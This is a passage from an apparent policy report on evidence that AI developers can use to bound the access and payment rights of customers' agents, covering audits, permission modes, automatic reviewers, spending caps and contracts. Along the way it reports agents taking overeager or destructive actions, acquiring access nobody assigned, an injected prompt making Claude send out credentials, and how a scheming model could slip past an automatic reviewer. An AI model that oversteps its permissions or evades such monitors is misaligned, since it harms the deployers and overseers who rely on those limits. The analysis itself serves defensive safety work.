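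Stored data helps only if someone examines it. The same blogger reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered 0.2 per cent of one category of the company's internal API traffic, and that the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating all occurred in that category. Keeping data for longer also will not reveal what rights a key carries if those rights never appear in a request.

Customers lose privacy when the developer collects this evidence. Requests to an agent can contain source code, contracts, patient records and letters to lawyers. Once the developer stores them, attackers can steal them, a court can order their disclosure, and the developer's staff or models can read them. A hospital or bank may have promised its clients that this will not happen. The blogger expects highly regulated customers to leave Anthropic over the change. If they leave or negotiate exemptions, the developer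 may lose this evidence about the organisations whose agents have the most consequential access.

A developer could reduce the drawbacks of retention by storing only the names and descriptions of tools, the amounts of requested payments and the number of calls, and deleting the conversations. That record would be enough to answer the question about suppliers' bank details. A developer may still want to keep the conversations to help detect attacks hidden in the content of requests, but the access claim alone doesn't justify keeping them.

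### Agents that borrow a person's login

If the retailer's head of engineering lets an agent work under her account, the agent can reach whatever she can, and every log records its actions as hers. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins for both reasons. He recommends that an agent always have its own identity and, when it works for one person, carry that person's identity as well, so that it can do only what both are permitted to do.

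Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which 31 per cent of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43 per cent used shared or generic accounts. Another 12 per cent were unsure how their systems represented agents. The answers overlap because many organisations used several methods. Most could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

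Outside observers have the same difficulty. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, found that some of what coding agents do on a computer is indistinguishable from ordinary activity, and some is indistinguishable from an intruder's. *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, discusses a dispute in which Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each web request, which Muse did not send. The piece compares this rule to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door.

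Giving agents their own identities helps, but it doesn't always separate their records from those of users. TecnoAndroid notes that Microsoft can assign an agent its own identity, but when the agent acts for a user, Microsoft's system attributes risky activity to the user. A developer therefore can't measure access by asking banks, shops or cloud providers how many agents hold rights with them, because their records will undercount agents. When an agent uses a person's login, the rights to record are that person's.

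### Auditing a sample of customers

The most direct way to learn what a credential allows is to look it up in the customer's systems. In the invented example, suppose the developer's contracts let it inspect the 580,000 deployments they cover. It audits a random sample of 3,000 and finds no agent with unrestricted payment rights.

This does not show that there are none. If a share *p* of all contracted deployments had such rights, the chance of finding none among *n* random picks would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

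(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 audits, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of unrestricted deployments is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That still allows 580 unrestricted deployments among the 580,000. At $50,000 each, they could spend $29 million, which is more than the $20 million the outside attack needs.

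| Audits with no unrestricted agent found | Upper bound on the share | Contracted deployments this allows | What they could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,800 | $290 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 580 | $29 million |
| 8,700 | 0.034% | 200 | $10 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 58 | $2.9 million |

The audit still lets the developer drop its earlier estimate of 0.2 per cent for these customers with some confidence, because if that estimate were right, the chance of a clean result in 3,000 audits would have been about one in 400. But to support the claim that the total is below 200, the developer would need about 8,700 clean audits, and even that would be enough only if there were no unrestricted agents among the 20,000 deployments it cannot see. The audit did not sample those deployments, so the developer's guess for them is still 1,000 unrestricted agents.

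The bound also assumes that the auditors find every unrestricted grant in the deployments they visit. If they find only half, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent, which was the developer's old estimate. They could easily miss some grants. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads the configuration files in a user's profile, so it misses MCP servers that a programmer has declared inside a single project. Auditors could also miss access granted through old credentials. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes trial projects that borrow an existing account or key and keep it when the agent goes into regular use.

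An agent may also gain access through other agents. Assodigitale retells a case from inside Anthropic, in which an agent for investigating technical failures had read-only access to logs, internal messages and draft documents. After Anthropic switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the agent asked a second agent, which had access to the code, to propose a fix. Nobody had changed the first agent's permissions. The outcome was harmless because a person reviewed the fix before it went live. But an auditor who checked only the first agent's credentials would have recorded that it could not change anything.

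Problems with the sample can also make a clean result misleading. If the developer asks to audit 4,000 deployments and the owners of 1,000 refuse, the result describes only deployments whose owners agree to an audit. At the same refusal rate, it would not cover about 145,000 of the 580,000 deployments. The developer may also be tempted to save money by visiting 30 customers and checking 100 deployments at each. If each customer sets up all its agents in the same way, this amounts to only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to almost 10 per cent, or about 55,000 deployments.

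API traffic can make audits more efficient. Suppose it shows that 30,000 of the contracted deployments have a payment tool. If the developer audits 3,000 of those and finds no unrestricted agent, the same 0.1 per cent bound means that at most 30 agents in that group are unrestricted, with $1.5 million between them. For the other 550,000, the developer is assuming that an agent without a payment tool cannot pay, which is false if the agent has a web browser and an employee's saved card. The developer would have to add agents with browsers or terminals to the group it samples, which could remove much of the efficiency gain.

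Auditors would also work faster if customers recorded permissions in a common form. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked frameworks for managing and auditing what agents may do third in importance among priorities for AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could sell such services, but RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

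### Surveys of over-privileged agents

Security companies' surveys are weak evidence for a safety case. The companies often report that most organisations have lost control of what their agents can access, and they may be right.

ITPro's article, a typical example, cites a survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. Non-human identities outnumbered employees at 83 per cent of organisations, and only 21 per cent had controls to govern them. A quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40 per cent six months earlier. The author is a manager at JumpCloud, which did the research and sells to organisations that want to manage such identities. The fall from 40 to 25 per cent would matter if it were real, but it could come from a different mix of respondents or a change in the question.

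The wording of a survey question can be enough to produce a large number. A 2025 report by Cisco and Splunk, quoted by Assodigitale and based on 650 heads of security, found that 92 per cent of large companies lacked full visibility of their AI identities. A company that had lost track of one test account would be among the 92 per cent. Claims in product launches are even vaguer. ChannelBuzz.ca's *Obsidian Security launches SaaS AI Agent Defense to protect data* (2025) says that agents "often carry broad privileges", but a developer can't work out from this what share of deployments have them.

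The main problem with these surveys is that they measure something different from what the safety case needs, and better sampling would not fix that. An agent is "over-privileged" if it has more access than its task requires. An agent that can read one folder too many is over-privileged but almost certainly harmless. An agent that administers a payment processor may need every right it has, and it could still take the inside route to the payments attack. The surveys also count organisations instead of agents, as Microsoft's figure does, and respondents can report only the grants they know about.

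Automated scans avoid that last problem. The software security company Snyk scanned the systems of companies working with it on a product and found that the top 1 per cent of developers with MCP servers installed ran 13 or more at once. The companies were not a random sample, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it illustrates how far the most connected users can be from typical ones.

### Public registries of tools

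Anyone can count the tools that programmers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) did this for the UK government's AI Security Institute, using the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. From 73,338 candidates, Stein identified 19,388 working descriptions of MCP servers, which offered 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing files, sending emails or moving money. Human experts agreed with 81 per cent of these labels.

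Tools that take actions rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Stein attributes the increase to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. These account for 14 per cent of published tools but 45 per cent of downloads. Because these popular tools can let an agent pay without a dedicated payment tool, payment tools are an even less reliable guide to which agents can pay.

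"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not whether an agent ever called it, which credential the owner supplied or what that credential allows. The counts also leave out private copies, servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots. The retailer's programmers might appear in the data, but its office worker probably would not. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies routinely use.

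Registries are more useful as an early warning. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein's study also tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a trial with the British government's financial authorities. If tools for changing suppliers' bank details began to spread in the same way, a developer could have its red team test them and its auditors look for them before most customers had connected one.

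## Default permissions and limits the developer enforces

Audits and traffic records show a developer which permissions customers have already granted. The developer can also influence which permissions they grant next by shipping cautious default settings, making the agent ask before it acts, or building in limits that customers cannot lift. Each of these measures supports an access claim only while it stays on, so a reviewer needs to know who can switch it off and how the developer would find out.

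| Setting | Who can switch it off | How the developer would know |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in documentation | Anyone, by ignoring it | Only by asking or auditing customers |
| Safe default | The user or deployer, often with one setting | Only if the product reports which setting is in use |
| Approval prompt | The user, by choosing a mode without prompts or by approving everything | Records of the answers, which don't show whether anyone read the question |
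| Automatic check of each action | The user or an administrator, by choosing another mode | Records of the checks, if they run on the developer's servers |
| Administrator's policy | The deployer's administrator | A copy of the policy, and evidence that it loaded on each machine |
| Enforced limit | Only the developer | Its own tests and logs |

The rows are ordered from the weakest support for a safety case to the strongest, not by how well each setting protects a particular customer. A retailer that follows all the advice may be safer than one with a careless administrator, but a developer can't show a reviewer that 600,000 deployments follow advice. For example, Anthropic tells people to skip Claude Code's permission checks only inside an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, which keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer. Little stops a hurried programmer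 from skipping them on a laptop that holds company credentials.

### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each have two kinds of control. A permission mode, or approval policy, sets when the agent must stop and ask. A sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The sandbox matters more for a claim about what the agent can access, because an approval prompt only adds a step before the same access.

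The comparison below draws on two versions of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and on two OpenAI pages, *Agent approvals & security* and *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting mode | Auto: a second model reviews actions in place of the user | Ask for approval: the agent works freely in the project folder and asks before it leaves the folder or uses the network |
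| A more cautious mode | Manual: the agent can read files, but asks before most other actions | Read-only: the agent asks before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network |
| Automatic review | Part of the starting mode | Optional, with the same sandbox |
| Least cautious mode | Bypass permissions: almost no prompts or checks | Full access: any file, and the network, without approval |
| What an administrator can do | Disable the auto and bypass modes | Restrict which sandbox and approval settings users can choose |

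Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and allows changes only in the project folder and temporary folders. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but in the setups Anthropic describes, the user or a settings file turns it on. In the ChatGPT desktop app, automatic review and full access don't appear in the menu until the user enables them in the settings.

Anthropic has changed its default permission mode quickly. When it introduced auto mode, programmers had to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026 it was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while sessions on Enterprise plans or with API keys still began in Manual mode. Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and on the cloud platforms that resell Claude, except for customers with its configuration for health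 data. A safety case written in September might have assumed that Enterprise users approve most commands by default, and Anthropic's update would have made that assumption false without any customer changing a setting.

The new default may be at least as safe as the old one, because an automatic check could stop actions that a tired user would approve. But the safety case must now rely on test results for the model that does the checking instead of facts about users.

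An administrator can fix some settings for a whole company. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change, though their changes last only until they next start Codex. A requirement can rule out full access. For business customers, Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but only on a "best-effort" basis. If the fetch fails and the computer holds no valid saved copy, Codex runs without those requirements. Administrators can instead install a requirements file on each machine.

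Letting sessions start without the policy is sensible for a product that people need for their work, since otherwise a fault at OpenAI could stop every programmer at a customer. But it weakens a safety case, because the developer would have to show how often this happens. Anthropic made the opposite choice for one of its checks, in which its servers review Claude Code's actions. If the servers return no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it.

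Records of these settings may also stay with the customer. Codex can export logs of approvals, tool results and blocked network requests, but the export is off by default and goes to a system the customer chooses. OpenAI makes activity logs available to Enterprise and education customers through its compliance platform. A developer that wants to cite the settings customers use in its safety case would need the right to count those settings.

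Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI enforces a comprehensive limit on what its agent can reach when it runs on a customer's own computer. Both ship a mode that removes nearly all restrictions, for customers who supply their own isolation. They enforce more on their own servers. Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely, and its cloud sessions ignore a setting in a settings file that would bypass permissions. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud version in its own containers and removes configured secrets before the agent starts work, though customers can still give it internet access. For the versions on customers' computers, a safety case should label most permission settings "merely expected", or "required of the deployer" if a contract demands them.

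### What an approval says about oversight

Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic adds that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of launch.

Attentive users could also approve 93 per cent of prompts, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Users who refuse 7 per cent of prompts at random would stop 7 per cent of the dangerous ones, while users who read every prompt might refuse the same share overall and stop all the dangerous ones. A developer that wants to count prompts as a restriction needs to know how often users refuse dangerous requests. It could measure this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real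 ones, as companies do when they send their staff fake phishing emails.

Experienced users tend to approve the agent's actions automatically and interrupt when needed. Anthropic now doubts that this habit will last as a form of oversight, because the agent's commands are getting more ambitious and users are starting to run several agents at once. Both changes make users less likely to notice when an agent goes off course.

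The value of a prompt also depends on who sees it. Anthropic thought prompts were workable for Claude Code because most of its users are programmers, who can read a command and judge its effects. It did not expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork for office work, so it ran that product's code inside a virtual machine instead. The retailer's office worker can judge "Pay Miller Timber $480?" quite well, but probably not a line of code that searches a folder and deletes whatever matches.

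A sandbox can make permission prompts more useful by reducing their number. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder and blocked network access by default, the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent. At that rate, a user who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16 and have more time to read each one.

### Automatic checks

Instead of constantly prompting the user, OpenAI can have a second agent review the first one's requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.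 Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The team tested safety on partly synthetic cases because real traffic inside OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by deleting data or weakening security. When someone had planted instructions for the agent, the reviewer refused 99.3 per cent of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2 per cent when deletion and tampering were included, although the team considers many of the additional misses too minor to block.

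Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83 per cent of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. The two companies used different tests, so these results don't show which check is better.

Either miss rate is too high for a catastrophe claim that rests on the check alone. If each attempt has a 17 per cent chance of getting past, an agent that makes three independent attempts gets at least one through about 43 per cent of the time:

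1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

At OpenAI's 9.7 per cent, the cumulative chance passes one half at the seventh attempt. Both companies limit repeated attempts. Anthropic's auto mode, for instance, goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

A model may also learn from each refusal. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, because a model that hides its aims may write a request that looks innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. In a control argument, the developer assumes that kind of model, so they can claim that automatic checks reduce accidents and stop some attacks, but they need something else to contain a determined agent.

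Customers can also weaken a check without switching it off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that companies can customise the reviewer's policy, as can individual users through their local settings. A developer that cites a 90.3 per cent refusal rate in a safety case should therefore state which policy it tested and how many deployments use that policy.

### Permissions for one task at a time

An automatic check judges each action, but the agent may already hold credentials that its current task doesn't need. Another approach is to predict which permissions the task needs and withhold the rest before the agent begins. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task came with a list of which of 15 permissions it needed.

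The system has three layers. The first limits each department to the permissions its staff might need. In the second, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent gets only the predicted permissions that the department's limit also allows. The third removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, unless company policy allows them for that department. Noyan trained the small model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

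To measure the reduction in risk, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The four riskiest permissions weigh 3, eight weigh 2 and three weigh 1, so an agent with all of them has a weight of 31. The score is the average share of that weight which the system takes away:

share removed = weight of the withheld permissions / 31

The department limit alone removed 27.9 per cent of the weight, and adding the task model raised this to 84.4 per cent. Both reductions look larger because the baseline is an agent that has every permission for every task. For many companies, the department limit is a fairer baseline. The task model removed 78.3 per cent of the weight that remained after that limit, which is still a large improvement over giving an agent everything its department might use.

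Of the 100 test tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed. The score counts those mistakes as improvements, so a system that withheld every permission would get 100 per cent. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for practical use should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that tasks need nine in ten of the permissions they are granted. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model doing the same job, left 11 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed at its main setting, but gave 42 per cent a permission they didn't need. For the small model, the figures were 21 per cent and 23 per cent respectively.

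The third layer changed nothing while the task model was working. When Noyan removed the model to simulate an attacker who had bypassed it, the rules cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan suggests applying these rules while the agent works, so that they block only an agent that tries to use both permissions. The study didn't test that version.

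This is early evidence from one independent researcher's evaluation, which used synthetic tasks and no live agent. A safety case would also need a different measure, because removing 84 per cent of the weight on average doesn't rule out that one agent kept the administrator's credential needed for the inside route to the payments attack. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description may also get the model to grant more permissions.

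Task-based scoping would still suit the retailer. An agent that copies order forms would never receive the payment card, and one that buys printer paper would receive it only for that purchase. Scoping would help less with the repository token, since an agent that needs one repository would still get access to all of them. Noyan found a similar problem in the test, where one permission, to read the database, accounted for a third of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better model.

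### Why limits sit outside the model

A developer can also train or instruct the model to respect limits. Anthropic does both, but argues for starting with the environment in which the agent runs, because training and instructions affect only what a model tends to do. Even a low failure rate may not be enough. Anthropic reports that, on a public test of resistance to planted instructions, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

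In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when a harmful instruction comes through a trusted user by sending an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A network block would have stopped the transfer however the model interpreted the request, and a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach would have prevented Claude from sending them.

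Limits outside the model also matter when nobody is attacking. Agents have sometimes obtained access that nobody assigned them, and Anthropic reports that its own models have done this. The company expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding ways around restrictions. The red team's test of reachable access should therefore include attempts to exceed the assigned permissions.

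The developer's limits can fail. An outsider showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through an internet address that the sandbox had to permit for the product to work. Anthropic has fixed the flaw and now treats approving an address as permitting everything an agent can do there. A safety case that limits agents to twelve addresses should therefore list what an agent can do at each one. Anthropic also found that widely used isolation software held up while the parts it had built itself failed, which suggests that a red team should start with the developer's own components.

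A sandbox may also not cover everything an agent can do. Claude Cowork's virtual machine confines the code that the agent runs to the folders the user has shared. But connectors that the user adds give the agent access to more than those folders, and tool servers installed on the user's computer run outside the virtual machine. If the retailer's office worker installs a tool that pays suppliers, the sandbox protects her other files but doesn't restrict payments from the card.

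Strong isolation can reduce the evidence available to the deployer. For example, companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy so far is to let administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it says does not replace live monitoring.

### What a spending cap achieves

Payment systems can also enforce a spending limit outside the model, by refusing any charge above it regardless of what the agent says. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper sign a mandate that can include a price limit. In the delegated-payment scheme that OpenAI published the same month, each payment token has a maximum amount and an expiry date. Many companies already use virtual cards with spending limits.

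These caps bind the agent, but the shopper or the company usually chooses the amount. A safety case can therefore treat the caps as conditions at best, unless the developer sets a ceiling that customers can't raise. A limit on each mandate or token also doesn't limit how many an agent may receive.

In the invented example, 1,160 contracted deployments can each reach $50,000. Suppose the developer runs a payment service, requires its API customers to send all agent payments through it, and caps unapproved spending at $500 per deployment over the six months the claim covers.

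| Deployments | Reach before the cap | Reach after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,160 contracted, previously unrestricted | $58 million | $580,000 |
| 1,000 unseen, unrestricted | $50 million | $50 million |
| All others, at $5 each | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $118 million | $60.6 million |

The cap removes 99 per cent of the money within reach of the contracted agents and about half of the total. The remaining $60.6 million is still about three times the cost of the $20 million attack. To bring the total below $20 million, the developer would have to show that at most 188 of the 20,000 unseen deployments, or less than 1 per cent, are unrestricted. It currently guesses 5 per cent. Lowering the cap for contracted customers to zero would remove only another $580,000.

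The period a cap covers is as important as the amount. A cap of $500 a month would allow the contracted agents $3.48 million in total over the six months. A cap of $500 a day would allow each of them about $91,000, more than the $50,000 it could reach with no cap. A cap of $500 per payment would not limit the total.

The developer must also check that payments go through its service. If one in ten of the 1,160 deployments can pay in some other way, such as with a card saved in a browser, those 116 agents can together spend $5.8 million, ten times what the table shows for all 1,160.

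Even with small caps, the agents limited to $5 can together spend about $10 million, twice the $5 million at which the developer might have promised to reopen its case. The combined amount grows with every new customer. In its own product, the developer could require a person's consent for each further payment once all agents there have spent a total of $1 million without approval. Customers could still buy what they liked, and the product's share of the spending possible without approval would fall from $7 million to $1 million.

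### If customers go elsewhere

Tight limits may drive customers to loosen their settings or switch to less restrictive products. The best evidence for this comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who report that frustration with approvals leads some Codex users to switch to full access, some to approve commands they don't understand, and others to write exceptions that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program written in that language. One configuration file had pre-approved starting Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

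OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it was introducing a product that asks for approval less often, and the post doesn't say how many users moved to full access. But the behaviour is believable and fits Anthropic's account of approval fatigue. Noyan's results suggest the same danger for task-based scoping. If nearly a quarter of tasks stall because a permission is missing, someone at the customer will probably turn the scoping off.

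In the invented example, the cap puts $57.4 million out of reach of contracted agents. Suppose it also annoys customers, who move about 23,000 deployments, or 4 per cent of the contracted ones, to platforms the developer can't see. If 5 per cent of agents on those platforms get unrestricted payment rights, about 1,150 of the moved agents would be unrestricted, and together they could reach about $57.4 million. That would cancel the cap's whole benefit, and the developer would also no longer be able to see the agents that moved.

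The inconvenience of limits is a reason to choose them carefully rather than to drop them. A prompt before every command interrupts every user all day, whereas a $500 cap on unapproved payments affects only customers whose agents spend more than that, and they can still approve larger payments themselves. The developer can also relax controls that add little to the access claim, such as by letting an agent work without prompts inside a sandbox with no network connection. OpenAI's reviewer similarly takes over most of the approvals without widening the sandbox.

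Customers with a good reason to exceed the cap need an official way to do so, or they will work around it. The developer could let a named person at the customer apply for a higher limit and count every exception in its safety case. Twenty exceptions at $50,000 each would add $1 million, more than all 1,160 agents could spend under the cap, but the developer would know the total.

When the developer tightens a limit, some customers will switch to another company's model. Their agents then drop out of the developer's total, so its safety case looks stronger even if the customers give their new agents more access than the old ones. A reviewer who is concerned about the payments attack, whichever company's model carries it out, should ask the developer how many customers left after the change and where they went.

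## What usage policies, contracts and law add

Where a developer can't build a limit into its software, it can write one into the terms that customers accept. A contract can settle who pays after an accident, make customers more careful, or entitle the developer to inspect a deployment and cut it off. Developers' standard terms deal mostly with who pays, which matters a great deal to the companies but doesn't support a safety claim. If agents shut down a country's card payments, shops can't take cards, whether a court blames the developer, the deployer or the user.

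*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the rule that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. It concludes that responsibility passes downstream to the agent's owner, who answers for what it does, and finally to the user, who is responsible for relying on it. This allocation of blame suits developers, but the same rule undermines a safety case that relies on what customers will do. A developer can promise that its own software will refuse a payment, but not that an office worker will keep the company card away from the agent.

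Moving responsibility downstream can also make a system less safe. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that in the United States, software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users. This can weaken risk management, because end users may have little practical control.

### What developers ask of customers who run agents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach them through a cloud platform or another company's software. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent must ensure its actions comply, including those it takes through tools, browsers and connected systems. Examples of forbidden uses in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* include running commands that try to raise privileges, making fraudulent payments, and using someone's stored credentials to enter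 their account without authorisation.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are more explicit that the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets. The customer is responsible for the agent's actions and purchases, and must set appropriate limits, review what it does and monitor the accounts it pays from. OpenAI may review or remove the outside apps that customers connect to ChatGPT, but accepts no obligation to do so, so a safety case can't assume that OpenAI has checked them.

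The developer may have no contract with the people who use the agent. An xAI agreement for customers who build its models into their own products creates no direct contract between xAI and those products' users. The customer is responsible to xAI for those users, and some customers may let their users build further products on top of theirs. A condition of use then has to pass through two or three contracts, and xAI can enforce only the first. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* similarly makes the customer responsible for people who use OpenAI's models through the customer's application.

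Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in areas such as medicine, credit, housing and employment before anyone relies on them. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and counts transactions among those actions. Anthropic's list doesn't include buying office supplies, editing code or administering a cloud account, so its review requirement wouldn't apply to any of the furniture retailer's three credentials.

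These requirements also change, so a safety case that relies on a policy should name the version. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* describes an earlier version of the review rule that covered only consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses. The current rule applies to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations.

The rights to inspect and to cut off access are more useful to a safety case. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic could use this to ask every API customer which payment credentials its agents hold. But a duty to answer questions doesn't give Anthropic the right to inspect a customer's systems. To carry out the 3,000 audits in the invented example, a developer would need a clause that lets its staff, or an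 auditor both sides trust, examine permissions in those systems.

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or its users are violating the usage policy. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which its Services Agreement appears to have replaced, also allowed suspension to prevent a credible risk of harm to any third party. A right to suspend over risk of harm would support an access claim better, because the developer could act on a dangerous set-up even if the customer had broken no rule.

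### Forbidden uses and permitted access

Either version of the payments attack would violate Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids disrupting critical infrastructure and entering financial systems without authorisation. But the policy doesn't forbid giving an agent the access that would make the attack possible. A payment processor can authorise an agent to use its systems by giving it an administrator's credential, and a retailer can give an agent access to $50,000 of its own money. Both companies can comply with every rule until the agent does something neither of them wanted.

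This gap matters little if the danger is a malicious customer, because he will eventually break the usage policy and the developer may catch him, but it matters a great deal if the danger is the model itself, as control arguments assume. An agent can also cause losses through incompetence alone. Gardhouse and colleagues retell a trial at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters in which Claude ran a vending machine, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nothing in their account suggests that the newspaper had violated its terms.

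One part of Anthropic's policy regulates access. When Claude controls equipment that could injure people and no human approves its actions, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose.

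The same approach would work for payments. A developer could write, "No agent may hold a payment credential that allows more than $500 of unapproved payments in six months, and the card issuer must enforce this limit." A customer would breach this rule by giving an agent a card without that limit, even before the agent bought anything. The developer could label the assumption that the limit is in place "required of the deployer" and would know what evidence to ask for.

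A developer may already have a way to add such a condition. OpenAI requires API customers to follow the applicable documentation and to ensure that their users do too, so advice in the documentation can become a contractual duty. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. Both routes are quick, but customers may never notice the rule.

### A test for contractual conditions

A reviewer can ask five questions about any condition that a safety case relies on. The table applies them to OpenAI's duty of oversight and to the invented $500 clause.

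| Question | Oversight "appropriate to the task" | The $500 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | No. Two honest customers could read it very differently | Yes. It gives an amount, a period and the party that enforces the limit |
| Does the customer know of it? | Perhaps, if someone has read the service terms | Yes, if a named person confirms it before payments are switched on |
| Can the developer detect a breach? | Rarely, because most oversight takes place in the customer's office | Partly. Large payment requests appear in API traffic, but the card's limit does not |
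| How fast does a sanction follow? | Slowly, because the parties can argue about what was appropriate | Within a day, if the contract allows immediate suspension |
| How often does the developer use it? | The developer should give the number of warnings and suspensions | The same, with the number of customers it asked for proof |

Customers may know less about the rules than a safety case assumes. Anthropic's commercial terms take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier, so a company can be bound by rules that none of its staff have read. Burgess observes that people often accept terms once, with little thought, and then forget them. At the retailer, the head of engineering may have accepted the terms in January, while the office worker who adds the card in February may never have seen them. For her to see the condition, it would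 have to appear on the screen where she enters the card number.

The number of sanctions is hard to interpret without an independent check. If the developer has suspended nobody under the $500 clause, all its customers may be complying, or the developer may not be checking. Suppose it audits 3,000 deployments at random and finds six breaches, none of which its ordinary monitoring had flagged. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that monitoring misses most breaches and that customers have little reason to expect to be caught.

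A customer's fear of detection can be put in numbers. Suppose unrestricted payments save the retailer $4,000 a year in staff time, and losing the agent would cost it $50,000. If it cared only about money, it would keep to the rule only if it expected at least an 8 per cent chance of losing the agent in a year for breaking it:

$4,000 / $50,000 = 0.08

Many companies keep their promises for reasons other than the threat of suspension, including their own auditors and their reputation. A developer that has never suspended a customer can't claim that this threat keeps payment limits in place.

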